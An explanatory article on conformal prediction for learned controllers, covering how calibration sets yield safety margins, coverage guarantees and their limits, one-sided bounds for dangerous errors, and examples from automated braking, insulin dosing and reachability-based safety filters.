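# Distribution-free error guarantees for learned controllers when one kind of error is more dangerous

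## How past errors become a safety margin

A learned controller chooses actions using at least one component trained from data. Engineers build such controllers for cars, aircraft, robots and insulin pumps. The trained component is often a neural network that estimates something the rest of the system depends on, such as the distance to an obstacle or a pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, and some of those estimates are wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of a model's past errors to set a safety margin for its future ones. The margin has a stated failure rate, and the method does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

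For example, a car approaching a stopped vehicle might brake according to a neural network's estimate of the gap between them. If the network overestimates the gap, the car brakes late. This is a dangerous-side error, one that makes the situation look safer than it is. An underestimate is a cautious-side error, which makes the situation look less safe than it is. It usually causes some needless braking, but in a case study in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), a car that relied on a neural estimate of distance braked early and collided with the car behind it.

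Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a braking system of this kind in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to the obstacle from camera images. A second, trained by trial and error, set the braking force so that the car would stop 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle from 90 to 100 km/h. The first network was off by 0.56 m on average on test images, and Cai and Koutsoukos used the average errors from training and testing to choose the 1 m lower limit. In a run with light rain, like that in the training images, the car stopped 1.98 m short. In another run, with heavier rain than in any training image, the estimation error grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

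Careful use of light-rain data cannot solve the separate problem of rain heavier than any in the training data. But even in light rain, a mean error of 0.56 m is weak support for a 1 m limit, because the mean could be 0.56 m whether errors never exceeded 1 m or did so more than half the time. The designer needs a margin to add to or subtract from each prediction, and needs to know how often the true value will fall outside it.

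How the margin is applied depends on the controller's design. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the system to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. The margin shrinks the space in which it may plan. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is non-negative inside a safe set, and imposes a condition on each action that keeps the state in that set. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists cars, quadrotors and walking robots among the applications. For the braking car, the number could be the gap minus the distance needed to stop. A controller that has only an estimate of the gap can subtract the margin from that estimate before checking the condition.

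### The procedure

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which splits the data into one part for training and another for measuring errors. The outline below follows Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

1. Train the model and freeze it. Hold out n cases that play no part in the training, each with its true value. These form the calibration set.
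2. Compute a score for each calibration case: a number that is larger when the prediction was worse.
3. Choose a miss rate target α, the largest acceptable probability that the true value falls outside the bound. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use that score as the margin for every new prediction.

For the car, a calibration case is one approach to a stopped vehicle, with the network's estimate at some chosen moment and the true gap from an accurate instrument. The plainest score is the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the truth in either direction. (A score that counts only overestimates suits braking better, but the argument for it is the same.)

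With n = 99 and α = 0.05, (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 1.4 m and the network estimates the gap at 30 m, the calibrated interval for the true gap is 28.6 to 31.4 m, and the car brakes as if the gap were 28.6 m. A miss is a true gap outside the interval. Coverage is the probability of no miss, which here is at least 95%.

Four of the 99 calibration errors were larger than the margin, assuming no ties. How far they exceeded it does not affect the margin. If the largest had been 11 m instead of 1.5 m, the 95th smallest score would still be 1.4 m.

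### Why the rank guarantees the coverage

The proof assumes only that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds, for example, when cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution or at random without replacement from a finite pool (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Because the model is frozen before calibration, the same fixed formula turns every case into a score. So if the n+1 cases are exchangeable, their scores are too.

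Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and line up all n+1 of them in order of size, the new one included. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to occupy each of the n+1 positions. The probability that it occupies position k or lower is therefore k/(n+1). Now, the new score is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, and this is the same as saying that it occupies position k or lower in the full line. Hence

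P(new score ≤ margin) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, this probability is exactly 95/100. Ties can only increase it. Without ties, rounding adds less than 1/(n+1), so the coverage is at most slightly above the target and, by this measure, the procedure is not overly cautious.

The formula uses n+1 because the new case also has a place in the ranking. The extra 1 matters when the sample is small. With 20 calibration cases and a 95% target, the formula gives rank 20, the largest score, with coverage of 20/21, or about 95.2%. Taking 95% of 20 instead would give rank 19, with coverage of only 19/21, or about 90.5%.

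The guarantee is called "distribution-free" because its proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, the inner workings of the network, or how well the network performs. It also holds at the actual sample size, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only in the limit of very large samples.

Distribution-free guarantees still assume exchangeability, which can easily fail on the road. Successive video frames from one approach depend on each other, and a winter drive is not interchangeable with a set of summer ones. Ordinary engineering practice can also break exchangeability. If a team calibrates two networks on the same 99 cases and keeps the one with the smaller error on them, the guarantee no longer strictly applies to that network, because the team used the calibration data to choose it. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain this in an exercise.

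The guarantee also doesn't keep the margin small. A poor network gets a large margin and still has correct coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the score function mostly determines whether the prediction sets are useful. Scores of random noise would still give valid coverage, but the sets would carry no information about the case at hand. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the car can drive sensibly with the margin it has been given, which is the practical question after calibration.

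Finally, the 95% is an average over situations. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. Similarly, a braking system that misses in 10% of night approaches and never by day has a 5% error rate if half the approaches are at night. Calibrating separately for a few broad groups, such as day and night, fixes this but requires more data. Vovk also proves that a method that guaranteed the coverage for each exact input, under every possible distribution, would usually have to return infinitely long intervals whenever the inputs vary continuously.

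### How many calibration cases the target requires

The rank k has to be a rank that exists. If ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is larger than n, the procedure calls for a score beyond the largest one observed, and the only margin that keeps the guarantee is infinite. A finite margin requires

(n+1)(1−α) ≤ n,

which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For α = 0.05, the minimum is 19 cases, and the margin is then the worst error seen. With 18 cases, the formula requires the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which does not exist. The guarantee then holds only if the car always allows for a gap of zero, which makes it useless.

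Stricter targets require many more cases. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand takes at least 999 cases, and one in a million takes at least 999,999, each a separate approach with a measured true gap. No choice of score avoids this, because the calculation uses only ranks. To guarantee a rate below 1/(n+1) with n cases, a designer must assume something about how errors behave beyond the largest one in the data, and the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

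### What one calibration set delivers

The probability in the proof covers the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. This makes the guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and situations, not for each one. But the designer draws only one calibration set, computes one margin from it, and installs that margin in every car. If the set contains unusually easy approaches, every car will keep using a margin that is too small.

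For a fixed calibration set, coverage is the fraction of all future scores that fall at or below the margin. This coverage varies with the calibration cases drawn, and its distribution is known exactly when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. Replacing each score by the fraction of the whole score distribution at or below it turns the calibration scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The coverage is the kth smallest of n such numbers, so it follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n+1−k.

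For 99 cases and α = 0.05, the coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Its mean is 95/100 = 0.95, which is the marginal guarantee. Its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.0475/101, so the standard deviation is about 0.022. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration sample gives low coverage.

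If a hundred teams each collected their own 99 approaches and calibrated the same network, their coverage would average about 95%. But about 44 of them would probably get a margin that covers less than 95% of future cases, including two or three whose margin covers less than 90%. No team could tell from its own 99 scores whether its margin fell short, or by how much.

More data narrows the spread slowly, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.007.

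The alternative is to take a higher rank. Under Vovk's two-parameter version of the guarantee, coverage is at least the stated level with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration draw. Suppose the designer has the same 99 cases and wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%. The 95th smallest score falls short of 95% coverage with probability 0.44, as above. The 98th smallest, which is the second worst error in the set, falls short with probability 0.039 and so meets the requirement. The margin is then larger, and may be much larger if the worst errors are far from the rest. A similar calculation shows that this stronger guarantee needs at least 59 cases, compared with 19 for the marginal one.

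These numbers come from the exact binomial form of Vovk's result. He also gives a simpler but cruder formula, based on a general inequality, which would require about 600 cases for the same confidence and coverage. Control researchers have begun to run the exact calculation in reverse. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the inverse of the Beta distribution to choose the size of the calibration set before collecting it.

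The two-parameter statement seems more natural for a margin that a manufacturer computes once and then uses for years, but it requires more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the Beta result for independent, identically distributed cases. They explain that nothing comparable holds under exchangeability alone, because the calibration scores need not settle near the true distribution as the sample grows.

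### From statistics to control

Bounds guaranteed to contain a given share of a population, whatever its distribution, are older than machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to the tolerance regions Wilks described in 1941 and 1942. They date the first form of conformal prediction to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders in 1999. A book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer followed in 2005.

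The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate value of the answer instead of setting data aside. This makes good use of a small sample but is far too slow for a large network that has to respond in a fraction of a second. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002 to save this computation. Vovk and some control researchers call it "inductive conformal prediction". It needs only one trained model and one sorted list of scores, and the car does a single subtraction at run time.

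Early uses of conformal prediction in control were mostly alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos scored how strange each camera image looked compared with 2,040 calibration images, and raised an alarm when strange images accumulated. They did not use calibration to correct the estimated gap. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2021) applied the method to classifiers. Its monitor computes a set of plausible labels and can raise an alarm when the set holds several labels or none.

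Soon after, researchers put margins inside the controller. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) cites papers, several from 2023 and 2024, on planning among moving agents, barrier functions and model predictive control. Lars Lindemann, Yiqi Zhao, Xinyi Yu, George Pappas and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh surveyed this literature in the magazine *IEEE Control Systems*.

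In the tutorial *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann and Deshmukh, who also co-wrote the survey, observe that a modern autonomous system may have learned parts in its perception, prediction and control all at once. Existing techniques for proving such a system safe either do not scale to networks of realistic size or give bounds too cautious to use. Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box, so its size does not matter, but the guarantee is probabilistic, whereas the older techniques aimed at a proof covering every case.

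Recent papers build the margin into particular controller designs. For example, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) does so for model predictive control, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) does so for barrier functions. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) applies the split procedure to a system steered by a neural controller. Its samples are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. Such samples are easy to generate in a simulator, but exchangeability is not guaranteed when a car meets its calibration cases one after another on the same wet road.

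## Deciding which error is dangerous and what to guarantee

Split conformal prediction works with any score, but the score determines which misses the guarantee covers. The absolute error gives the same score to an overestimate of the gap and an equally large underestimate. The 95% interval from 28.6 to 31.4 m therefore limits the total rate of misses, but not how they divide between its two ends. If the network's worst errors are all overestimates, the true gap is below 28.6 m in every miss, and the whole 5% falls on the dangerous side. A designer who assumed 2.5% at each end would expect only half that rate of dangerous misses. If the worst errors are all underestimates, the car's margin is larger than it needs to be, because errors that could only have made the car stop early determine its size.

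Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, simulated this by drawing 3,000 observations at a time from a heavy-tailed distribution with a long lower tail and forecasting them with a model that assumes normally distributed errors. Across 500 repetitions, standard 90% conformal intervals had satisfactory overall coverage, but the true value fell below the lower end more often than the intended 5% and above the upper end less often.

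To find out which bound matters, a designer has to trace how an error in each input affects the controller's action. Overestimating the gap delays braking. Overestimating the tyres' grip does too, because the controller then calculates too short a stopping distance. Underestimating how fast the gap is closing also delays braking. The same controller may therefore need lower bounds on the gap and the grip, but an upper bound on the closing speed.

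### The quantile that a cost ratio implies

Suppose the car acts on an assumed gap a while the true gap is Y. Each metre by which a exceeds Y costs c_o, and each metre by which it falls short costs c_u. The expected cost is

C(a) = c_o E[(a − Y)₊] + c_u E[(Y − a)₊],

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Let F(a) be the probability that the true gap is at most a. Raising a slightly adds cost at the rate c_o in the cases where a is already too long, which have probability F(a), and saves cost at the rate c_u in the others. Hence

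C′(a) = c_o F(a) − c_u (1 − F(a)),

and this is zero when F(a) = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

With a cost ratio of 19 to 1, the fraction is 1/20, so the policy with the lowest expected cost is to act on the 5% quantile, the length that the true gap falls below 5% of the time. If the chance of overestimating the gap were 10%, acting on a slightly shorter length would save 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 per metre and add 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so it would be worthwhile. At 2%, it would save 0.38 and add 0.98, so it would not. The saving and the added cost are equal only at 5%.

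In economics this is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost in the same form and point out that multiplying both costs by the same factor leaves the quantile unchanged. The car's designer therefore needs to know only the ratio of the two costs. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the optimality of quantile forecasts under such costs to Koenker and Bassett (1978) and Christoffersen and Diebold (1997).

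Strictly, F is the distribution of the true gap given everything the car can observe, which nobody knows. But the same calculation applies to a fixed margin that the car subtracts from every estimate. The fixed margin with the lowest expected loss is the one for which the estimate exceeds the true gap by more than the margin with probability c_u/(c_u + c_o). A one-sided conformal margin whose target miss rate is that fraction approximates it from data.

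Conversely, any one-sided target α implies a cost ratio of (1 − α)/α. An engineer who asks for one miss in a million is in effect treating a metre of overestimation as 999,999 times as bad as a metre of underestimation. The implied ratio is the smallest number of calibration cases that gives a finite margin, so a ratio of 19 to 1 needs at least 19 cases.

### When harm jumps at a threshold

A constant cost per metre is a poor description of a crash. A car that plans to stop 1 m short of the obstacle can absorb an overestimate of 0.9 m, but at 1.1 m it hits. Suppose that overestimates cost nothing until they exceed the margin m by more than a buffer b, and that any larger one costs a fixed amount K. Write D for the estimate minus the true gap. The expected cost is then

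K P(D > m + b) + c_u E[(m − D)₊],

and, at a minimum, K f(m + b) = c_u P(D < m), where f is the density of D.

The cost ratio no longer determines the miss rate. Two networks with identical costs can have different best miss rates, because the best margin depends on f(m + b), the rate at which the collision probability falls as the margin grows. A few hundred calibration cases contain almost no information about f(m + b), because it describes errors far out in the tail. A designer in this position would do better to choose a tolerable collision rate directly and calibrate to that.

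Milder departures from linear cost also break the rule. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) replaces the linear losses with powers and has to solve the problem separately for uniform and exponential demand. With squared losses, for example, the best a satisfies c_o E[(a − Y)₊] = c_u E[(Y − a)₊], which depends on the size of the errors as well as their frequency. The rule still holds in the realistic case where a metre of error matters more at short range than at long range, as long as this is true in both directions, because the designer can then rescale the distance and the quantile stays the same.

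### Four guarantees to choose from

Let L be the lower bound on which the car acts and U an upper bound on the same gap.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| One-sided coverage | P(Y < L) ≤ α |
| Separate miss rates | P(Y < L) ≤ α₁ and P(Y > U) ≤ α₂ |
| Missed dangers among dangerous cases | P(no alarm, given a dangerous case) ≤ α |
| Expected cost | E[loss] ≤ a chosen limit |

One-sided coverage is the natural choice for the braking car when nothing is following it. Errors on the cautious side don't count as misses, so the whole allowance α is available for errors that can kill. However, the guarantee doesn't limit needless braking, and even a bound of zero metres satisfies it.

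If errors on both sides do harm, it is better to set a separate miss rate for each side. Cuonzo and Deliu give the example of patients with high blood pressure after surgery, for whom a spike may trigger a stroke but very low pressure is also a concern. Their method calibrates a lower and an upper bound independently and keeps the values in between. With miss rates of α₁ = 1% and α₂ = 4% for the two bounds, the interval misses at most 5% of the time. The stricter bound determines how much data the designer needs. Here the 1% bound needs 99 cases, and the 4% bound needs 24.

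Cuonzo and Deliu warn that such an interval may cover the true value more often than the target rate, by an amount that does not vanish as data accumulate. This seems to be a weakness of their proof, not of the method. If L is below U, a true value cannot be both below L and above U, so the two miss rates add up, and *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds the excess by 2/(n+1). Cuonzo and Deliu's intervals were, however, slightly wider than standard ones in the simulations.

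Some methods choose the split between α₁ and α₂ to make the interval short. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026) shows that assigning more of the misses to a heavy tail, instead of splitting them equally, can shorten the interval substantially. For a controller this could be the wrong choice, because the heavy tail may be the dangerous one. The designer should base the split on how harmful each error is, and must fix it without looking at the calibration data, or the guarantees for the two sides may no longer hold.

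An alarm needs the third guarantee. Suppose one approach in a hundred requires emergency braking. A monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 1% of approaches, so it meets an overall error target of 5% even though it misses every dangerous case. Measuring misses as a fraction of dangerous cases rules out such a monitor, but the calibration set must then consist of dangerous cases, which are usually scarce.

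The first three guarantees ignore how far an error exceeds the bound. A limit on expected loss can account for this, but it requires a loss function that people can agree on. Methods that control expected loss without distributional assumptions also generally need an upper limit on the loss.

### What to do with a prediction set

A correct bound does not determine what the controller should do with it. A common approach in robust control is to prepare for the worst value the bound allows. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) identifies a type of decision maker for whom this approach is optimal, although it can look overly cautious.

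In the setting Kiyani and colleagues study, an agent sees an input x, chooses an action a, and receives a utility u(a, y) that depends on the unknown outcome y. The agent aims for the highest average utility level ν(x) that it can reach with probability at least 1 − α. In finance, such a level is called value at risk. Suppose first that the agent knows only a prediction set for y with coverage 1 − α. For α below 0.5, they prove that the agent should choose the action whose lowest utility over the set is highest, and that no other rule does better against the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage.

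Their second result is more surprising. Replacing a full probability distribution with a set appears to discard information, and one would expect an agent who knew the distribution to do better. It does not, provided that the set is well chosen. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof for a single observation:

1. Fix an action, and let v be the highest utility that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α.
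2. Collect every outcome for which the action's utility is at least v. By the definition of v, this set has coverage of at least 1 − α, and the worst outcome in it still gives at least v.
3. No other set with that coverage can promise more. The action reaches its worst utility within any such set with probability at least 1 − α, so that utility cannot exceed v.

The best worst case over all sets with the required coverage therefore equals v. This holds for every action, including the best one.

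The proof also shows that a well-chosen set contains the outcomes that are good enough for a particular action, not the ones closest to the prediction. If a longer gap never makes a given braking plan worse, the set consists of all gaps above some length, which is a one-sided bound. If stopping far too early also matters, the set has an upper limit as well, but it need not be symmetric around the prediction.

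Optimality here assumes that the data distribution is known. For real data, Kiyani and colleagues provide a calibration algorithm. If the data are exchangeable, the utility is at least the promised level with probability at least 1 − α, no matter how poor the model is.

Value at risk limits how often things go wrong but not how badly, as Simeone points out. A braking plan that fails in 5% of cases by touching a bumper at walking pace can have the same value at risk as one that fails in 5% of cases at full speed. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore study an agent who minimises expected loss. The coverage guarantee leaves a probability of up to α unaccounted for, and in the worst case all of it sits on the most harmful outcome outside the set. They prove that the largest possible expected loss of an action is

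ℓ_in + α (ℓ_out − ℓ_in)₊,

where ℓ_in is the action's greatest loss inside the set and ℓ_out its greatest loss outside. The agent should choose the action that makes this smallest. With α = 0, the rule reduces to planning for the worst case in the set.

The costs in their toy driving experiment show how the two rules can choose different actions. The car can keep going, stop, or turn left or right. A collision costs 60. Stopping costs 6 if the road ahead is clear and 2 if it is blocked, while a turn costs 3, plus 2 if it was unnecessary. Suppose the prediction set says that both sides are free but leaves open whether something is ahead. Within the set, keeping going may cost 60, stopping at most 6 and turning left at most 5, so a car that considers only the set would turn left. But if there is a vehicle on the left, the turn costs 65. The largest possible expected loss from turning is 5 +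 60α, which exceeds the 6 for stopping once α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. At α = 5%, it is 8, so the car should stop.

Wang and Dobriban ran a ready-made object detector on images of driving scenes from BDD100K. They built prediction sets by three standard methods and applied both rules to the same sets. Their rule gave lower average losses once α reached 3%, roughly as expected from the arithmetic above. The average loss of Kiyani and colleagues' complete method began to rise at about the same point. Wang and Dobriban also measured the rate of critical mistakes, which is the share of images in each hazardous state for which the chosen action incurred the collision cost. Their complete method had lower rates than Kiyani and colleagues' across the hazardous states. They plot the rates averaged over 20 random splits of the data and give no counts.

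A second experiment, on chest X-rays, suggests that the difference between the methods depends on the size of the worst loss. With the losses that Kiyani and colleagues had used, the two decision rules performed almost identically on the standard sets. When Wang and Dobriban increased the loss tenfold for severe mismatches, such as doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia, their complete method almost eliminated critical mistakes, while the rates for Kiyani and colleagues' method hardly changed.

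The driving experiment is weak evidence about real driving. Each decision was based on a single photograph, and the researchers inferred how close an object was from the position and height of a box in the image. The theory behind the rule also assumes coverage for each input, while the algorithm guarantees it only on average. Still, the argument for counting outcomes outside the set doesn't depend on the experiment, and for a braking car those outcomes include most of the collisions.

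The difficulty is that someone has to assign a number to the worst possible loss. If the set indicates that the road is completely clear, the expected loss from driving on is at most 60α and the loss from stopping is 6, so the car should drive on only if α is below 10%. If the loss from a collision were 6,000 instead of 60, α would have to be below 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. If the loss had no upper limit, the car would always have to stop.

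### Insulin dosing, where both errors harm

An insulin controller predicts a patient's blood glucose and chooses a dose. If the prediction is too high, the dose is too large and glucose may fall to a dangerous level. If the prediction is too low, the patient gets too little insulin and glucose stays high. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning*, describe the harm from low glucose as immediate and more severe than the harm from a temporary high. But poor long-term glucose control can damage the eyes and kidneys. A controller that gave no insulin would never cause a low, but it would also fail to treat high glucose.

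They wrote this asymmetry into the cost that the controller minimises, and Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, adopted a similar form. The cost is the squared distance between predicted glucose and a target, times a weight. Above the target the weight stays at its base value. At d mg/dL below the target, the 2026 settings multiply the base value by

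1 + 4/(1 + e^(10 − d)).

The factor is about 1.03 at 5 mg/dL below the target, 3 at 10 and almost exactly 5 at 20. The controller therefore penalizes small deviations about equally in both directions and doesn't overreact near the target. The penalty for a prediction 20 mg/dL below the target is five times the penalty for one 20 mg/dL above it. The controller also applies an exponential to the total penalty before averaging over possible glucose paths, so if two doses have the same average penalty, it favors the one with the less uncertain outcome.

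A factor of five is modest, since it would still put glucose below the target one time in six if the costs were linear. Much of the protection against low glucose must come from the target, which lies between 100 and 160 mg/dL in the two hours after a meal, well above the clinical threshold of 70 mg/dL. The cost function also doesn't guarantee a miss rate. If a designer wanted that guarantee, separate miss rates would suit the problem, with a strict limit for lows and a looser one for highs.

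Cai and colleagues tested the 2026 controller on ten virtual adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts, with errors of up to 30% in the patients' carbohydrate counts. They compared it with a standard dose calculator that had each virtual patient's true settings. The controller kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a median of 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the calculator, and the median time below 70 mg/dL was zero for both.

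The trade-off between the two errors appeared when Cai and colleagues set the patients' background insulin 10% too high, which makes lows more likely. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.3% with the controller and 0.5% with the calculator, a difference that could easily be chance. Average glucose was higher with the controller, at 130.1 mg/dL compared with 121.8. They also ran the controller on records from 95 hospital patients, none of whom received the doses it chose. Its meal doses were within 20% of the clinicians' in 65% of decisions for type 1 diabetes and 73% for type 2. They didn't run the controller with equal weights on both sides, so the results don't show how much of its performance is due to the asymmetric cost.

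## Computing a bound on the dangerous side and acting on it

For the braking car, where overestimating the gap is the dangerous error, the calibration procedure needs only a different score:

s = max(0, predicted gap − true gap).

This is the size of the overestimate, or zero if the estimate was correct or too short. The designer takes the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the margin q, as before, and the car acts on the lower bound

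L = predicted gap − q.

The true gap is below L exactly when the new score exceeds q, so the ranking argument applies unchanged and gives P(true gap < L) ≤ α.

This margin is smaller than a two-sided one by an amount that depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m, and the calibration set is large, then at α = 0.05 the one-sided margin is 1.64 m and the margin from absolute errors is 1.96 m. The second is larger because underestimates make up half of the 5% of errors that exceed it.

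The difference can be much larger with skewed errors, or it can vanish. Suppose the network never overestimates the gap by more than 1 m but sometimes underestimates it badly, so that the error is 1 m minus an exponential random number with a mean of 1 m. The mean error is still zero and the standard deviation is still 1 m. The table compares this case with its mirror image.

| Errors | One-sided margin | Two-sided margin | Dangerous misses with the two-sided margin |
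|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 m | 1.96 m | 2.5% |
| Long tail of underestimates | 0.95 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Long tail of overestimates | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 5% |

In the last row, the one-sided score does not reduce the margin, because every miss of the two-sided interval is already an overestimate. Holding dangerous misses to 2.5% would require a margin of 2.69 m.

Cuonzo and Deliu's skewed simulation resembles that row. In it, calibrating the two ends of the interval separately cut misses below the interval from 9.5% to 4.8%, but raised misses above it from almost none to 4.1% and made the intervals about 15% wider. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, credit separate calibration to Linusson and colleagues (2014). They point out that a biased model causes the same imbalance even if the noise is symmetric.

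### Letting the margin vary with the situation

A fixed margin is the same on a clear day and in heavy rain. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) instead starts from a model that estimates quantiles of the true value given the input, then calibrates those estimates.

To estimate the α quantile, they train the model with a loss that charges 1 − α for each unit by which the output exceeds the truth and α for each unit by which it falls short. This is the linear cost from the newsvendor problem, with a ratio of 19 to 1 at α = 0.05. For a two-sided 90% interval, they estimate a 5% quantile q_lo(x) and a 95% quantile q_hi(x), and give each calibration case the score

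max(q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)).

The score is how far the true value y lies outside the interval, and is negative if y lies inside. Both ends of the interval then move outwards by the score of the usual rank, or inwards if that score is negative.

The calibration step is necessary because quantile models can be badly wrong. Across 11 datasets, Romano and colleagues found that uncalibrated quantile networks covered 88.5% of cases on average when the target was 90%. They cite another experiment with a 95% target in which coverage could fall well below 50%, depending on the training settings. Calibration brought the average across the 11 datasets to 90.05%. The calibrated intervals had an average length of 1.40, compared with 2.16 for ordinary networks with a fixed margin.

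Like the absolute error, this score does not show which side the error was on, so the single correction guarantees only the total coverage. Romano and colleagues therefore also prove a version that computes a separate correction from each of two lists of scores, q_lo(x) − y and y − q_hi(x), so that each end of the interval has its own guaranteed miss rate. With separate corrections, the average interval length rose from 1.40 to 1.58.

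A car that acts only on the lower bound doesn't need the upper quantile, just one network for the 5% quantile and one correction. Suppose the network gives 29.0 m for a clear-day image and 25.5 m for a rainy one, and the correction is 0.4 m. The car then brakes as if the gaps were 28.6 m and 25.1 m. The 5% miss rate is still an average over situations, so if the network underestimates how much rain affects its accuracy, most of the misses may occur in rain.

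The guarantee holds with or without the max(0, ·), but with a quantile network it is better to drop it and keep the sign of the score. A network whose lower quantile is already too cautious produces mostly negative scores, and only a negative correction can raise the bound. In the skewed simulation by Cuonzo and Deliu, the truncated score left the harmless end of the interval so far out that no outcomes fell beyond it, and the intervals were 22% wider than with the signed score.

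### Switching to a backup policy

The car can use a bound on the gap directly to decide whether to brake. For a manoeuvre such as overtaking, no single distance determines whether an action is safe, so engineers may train a network to estimate safety itself. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, the value of a state is the smallest clearance the system will have from then on if it acts as safely as possible. If the value is zero or below, a failure is unavoidable. The computation needed to find this value exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers approximate it by reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. This produces a learned value V and a backup policy meant to achieve it.

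The learned value may overstate what the backup policy achieves. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate the size of this overestimate and use the result in a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action when the predicted outcome is not safe enough.

1. Run the ordinary controller in simulation, and switch to the backup policy whenever V is zero or less at the predicted next state.
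2. Pick one state x at random from each run. Simulate the backup policy from there and record the value V*(x) that it achieves.
3. Score each state by max(0, V(x) − V*(x)) and compute the margin q.
4. In use, predict the next state under the ordinary controller's action. If V − q is positive there, apply the action. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

The filter lets an action through only if the backup policy could probably still avoid a failure afterwards, so when the filter switches to the backup policy, the car should be in a state that policy can handle. But the guarantee applies to a single state drawn from the same distribution as the calibration states. A run passes through up to 200 states, and the new threshold changes which ones it reaches.

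Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake the vehicle ahead and avoid an oncoming one. The state had ten variables. The ordinary controller only held its course and speed. They trained five value networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states. The table gives the results at α = 0.06, where a violation is a collision or a departure from the road.

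| Filter | Margin q | Violations in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| All five, choosing a backup at every step | – | 2 |
| All five, keeping the first backup chosen | – | 3 |

Every filter helped, but violations increased with the margin. Tabbara and colleagues attribute model 2's poor result to excessive caution. A wide margin makes the filter switch to the backup policy while the other vehicles are still far away, and the policy had rarely encountered such states in training.

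It's also possible that the violations came from a bad backup policy rather than from the margin, since that policy was trained with Model 2, which overstated its safety the most. Reducing α for a given model helps separate the two explanations, because it widens the margin without changing the policy. When Tabbara and colleagues varied α, violations did not fall steadily as the margins widened. This suggests that switching early does some harm, but with 50 trials per setting the pattern could be noise.

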